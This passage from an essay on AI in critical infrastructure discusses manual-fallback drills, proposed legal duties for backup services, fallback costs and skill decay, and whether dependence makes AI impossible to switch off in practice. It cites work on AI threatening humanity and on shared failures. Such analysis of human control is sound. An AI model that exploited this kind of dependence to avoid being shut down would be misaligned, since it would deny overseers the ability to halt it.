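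Another proposal would have chemical plants prove in regular drills that their staff can run them for 72 hours without AI. The plant would write down what triggers the switch, such as corrupted sensor data, valves that start to oscillate after the AI moves them, or readings close to a safety limit. A control-room operator could switch off the AI without asking anyone, and the shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off. Security staff would investigate but could not delay an urgent decision. These rules would have answered the question the operators at Yokkaichi were phoning to ask.

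The drill would also measure how long the crew takes to bring the plant under stable manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. For the column that drifts towards flooding, that time determines how close to the limit the AI can safely run it. After the drill, the AI would at first only advise, while operators control the valves and compare its suggestions with their own choices.

A successful drill is good evidence, but managers usually schedule drills for a calm day with a full crew, whereas a real failure may come at night during a storm. Even if a crew passes ten representative drills out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 30 successes out of 30, it could still be nearly 10 per cent. Most plants could not safely or affordably take the AI off a real unit that often, but they could run most of the drills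 on a simulator, such as the one Yokogawa used to train its AI, and confirm the results with an occasional drill on the plant itself.

A 72-hour drill is also long enough to test staffing. Each manual post needs at least two qualified people working alternate 12-hour shifts, and a third in case one is ill. A plant that has kept only one expert for each unit might pass a two-hour drill but fail on the second night of a longer one.

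### Backups that do not depend on AI

Perez proposes several legal duties for when a stop fails or leaves people without a service. Under the first, the supplier of equipment that an AI agent controls would have to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone nearby could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. Perez's example is an oven that an agent lets overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system.

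A stop control on an oven only has to cut off the heat. On a reactor's cooling pump, it should disconnect the AI and start a simple thermostat, leaving the power on. Perez accepts that such a control protects only against hazards that someone on the spot can interrupt. A passer-by at a refinery should be able to raise the alarm but not shut a valve.

The second duty would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep up a minimum service while their AI was off, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. The minimum would differ between sectors. Perez notes that American continuity rules already require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to plan for emergencies and recovery, but not to be able to provide their services without AI. The EU's AI Act lists backup plans only as an option for making high-risk systems robust.

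This proposal is more flexible than a fixed 72 hours, which is useful because the right period depends on the service. The city with 27 hours of stored water needs a fallback within a day, while a library could close for a week. The minimum would still have to be a testable number, such as 100 litres per person per day. Otherwise, a utility could claim to be maintaining supplies when half its customers had no water.

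Perez would also delay some actions, such as making a large transfer final, so that people have time to reverse them. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. In the CrowdStrike failure, a printed list of the day's patients and their allergies would have helped a doctor more than a backup file that needed a working computer.

Regulators have so far relied on guidance. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies warn that an AI's model of a process can drift from reality over time, and that AI may lead people to bypass safety procedures. One of their four principles covers what *Secure by Design*,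 a CISO Insights podcast on the guidance, calls "oversight and failsafe practices". The advice is sound, but it isn't binding, and what counts as "failsafe" differs between a conveyor belt and a water supply.

### Cost, lost skills and shared faults

Companies can object that a fallback costs money and may never be used. Suppose drills, training and spare equipment cost a plant $200,000 a year, and losing the AI would cost it $3 million without them or $500,000 with them. If the plant loses its AI once every five years, the fallback saves an average of $500,000 a year and is worth having. If it happens once in 20 years, the average saving is $125,000 a year, and the plant would do better to accept a shutdown. That calculation includes only the plant's own losses. A water company's customers would lose much more than the company, which is a good reason for the law to require a fallback there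 and let a paint factory decide for itself.

A more serious objection is that people lose skills they don't use. Some recent evidence comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent some months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

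Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. A plant operator may similarly remember how to move a valve but not which valve to move. Drills should therefore include working out what has gone wrong, as well as following a known procedure. Drills can't fully replace daily practice, so a plant could also have its operators run the unit by hand for one shift a month, well within its limits, even though this uses more steam.

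The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the AI. Suppose each is out of action on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both are out on one day in 10,000. But if 5 per cent of the AI's failures also disable the fallback, both are out on about one day in 1,700. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, a hospital that plans to send its patients to a neighbouring hospital gains little if both have lost the same model.

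Using different equipment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Although safety controllers are separate from a plant's ordinary controls, Perez recalls that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A mechanical relief valve or a person with a wrench is a better last resort because neither shares software's weaknesses. Companies can also update the AI and its fallback on different days, since an update can reach many machines within an hour and a half, as CrowdStrike's did.

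### Can people still unplug the AI they depend on?

If fallbacks are missing or have decayed, a system can become impossible to switch off in practice even though the switch works. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion at the British Foreign Office, compares such systems with banks that are "too big to fail". Removing the systems would damage other things people value, so those people would have a reason to object, and it is unclear who would agree to switch the systems off. The essay predicts that emotional dependence will matter about as much as economic dependence, because some users will see an AI as a friend or partner.

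Halting a model is economically worthwhile when the expected harm from leaving it running exceeds the cost of doing without it. Suppose a fault in a widely used model would do an expected $50 million of harm in the week it takes to repair. If a week without the model costs society $35 million, halting it is right. A year later, twice as many businesses rely on the model, so the same week costs $70 million and halting is no longer worthwhile, although the fault is just as dangerous. A fallback that preserved 60 per cent of the service would reduce the cost to $28 million, making the halt worthwhile again. People will therefore tolerate more danger from a model as they come to depend on it, but less if they have a fallback.

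There is already some evidence of this kind of pressure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, some because they had grown attached to it. The company made it available again to paying users within days but retired it from ChatGPT the following February, so the attachment only delayed the decision.

There is stronger evidence that people can still switch off today's AI. Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models from all users in June 2026, and people managed without them for 19 days. The staff at Yokkaichi are confident that they can return to ordinary control, and the mining company with 100 advanced controllers has thousands of simpler ones beneath them. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that handing work to AI doesn't in itself mean losing control, as long as people keep the right to decide and have something to replace the AI with.

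None of this evidence covers the hardest case, because nobody has withdrawn every model from a major provider after years of use, or all the leading models at once. Only one of Anthropic's two models was open to the public, it had been out for just three days, and the company's older models remained available. No single AI system today seems impossible to switch off, but particular organisations may already be unable to manage without theirs for long, and many won't know until they try. A hospital or a water company could find out fairly easily by switching its AI off for an hour on a quiet day, with staff ready to turn it back on, and then for a whole shift if that goes well.
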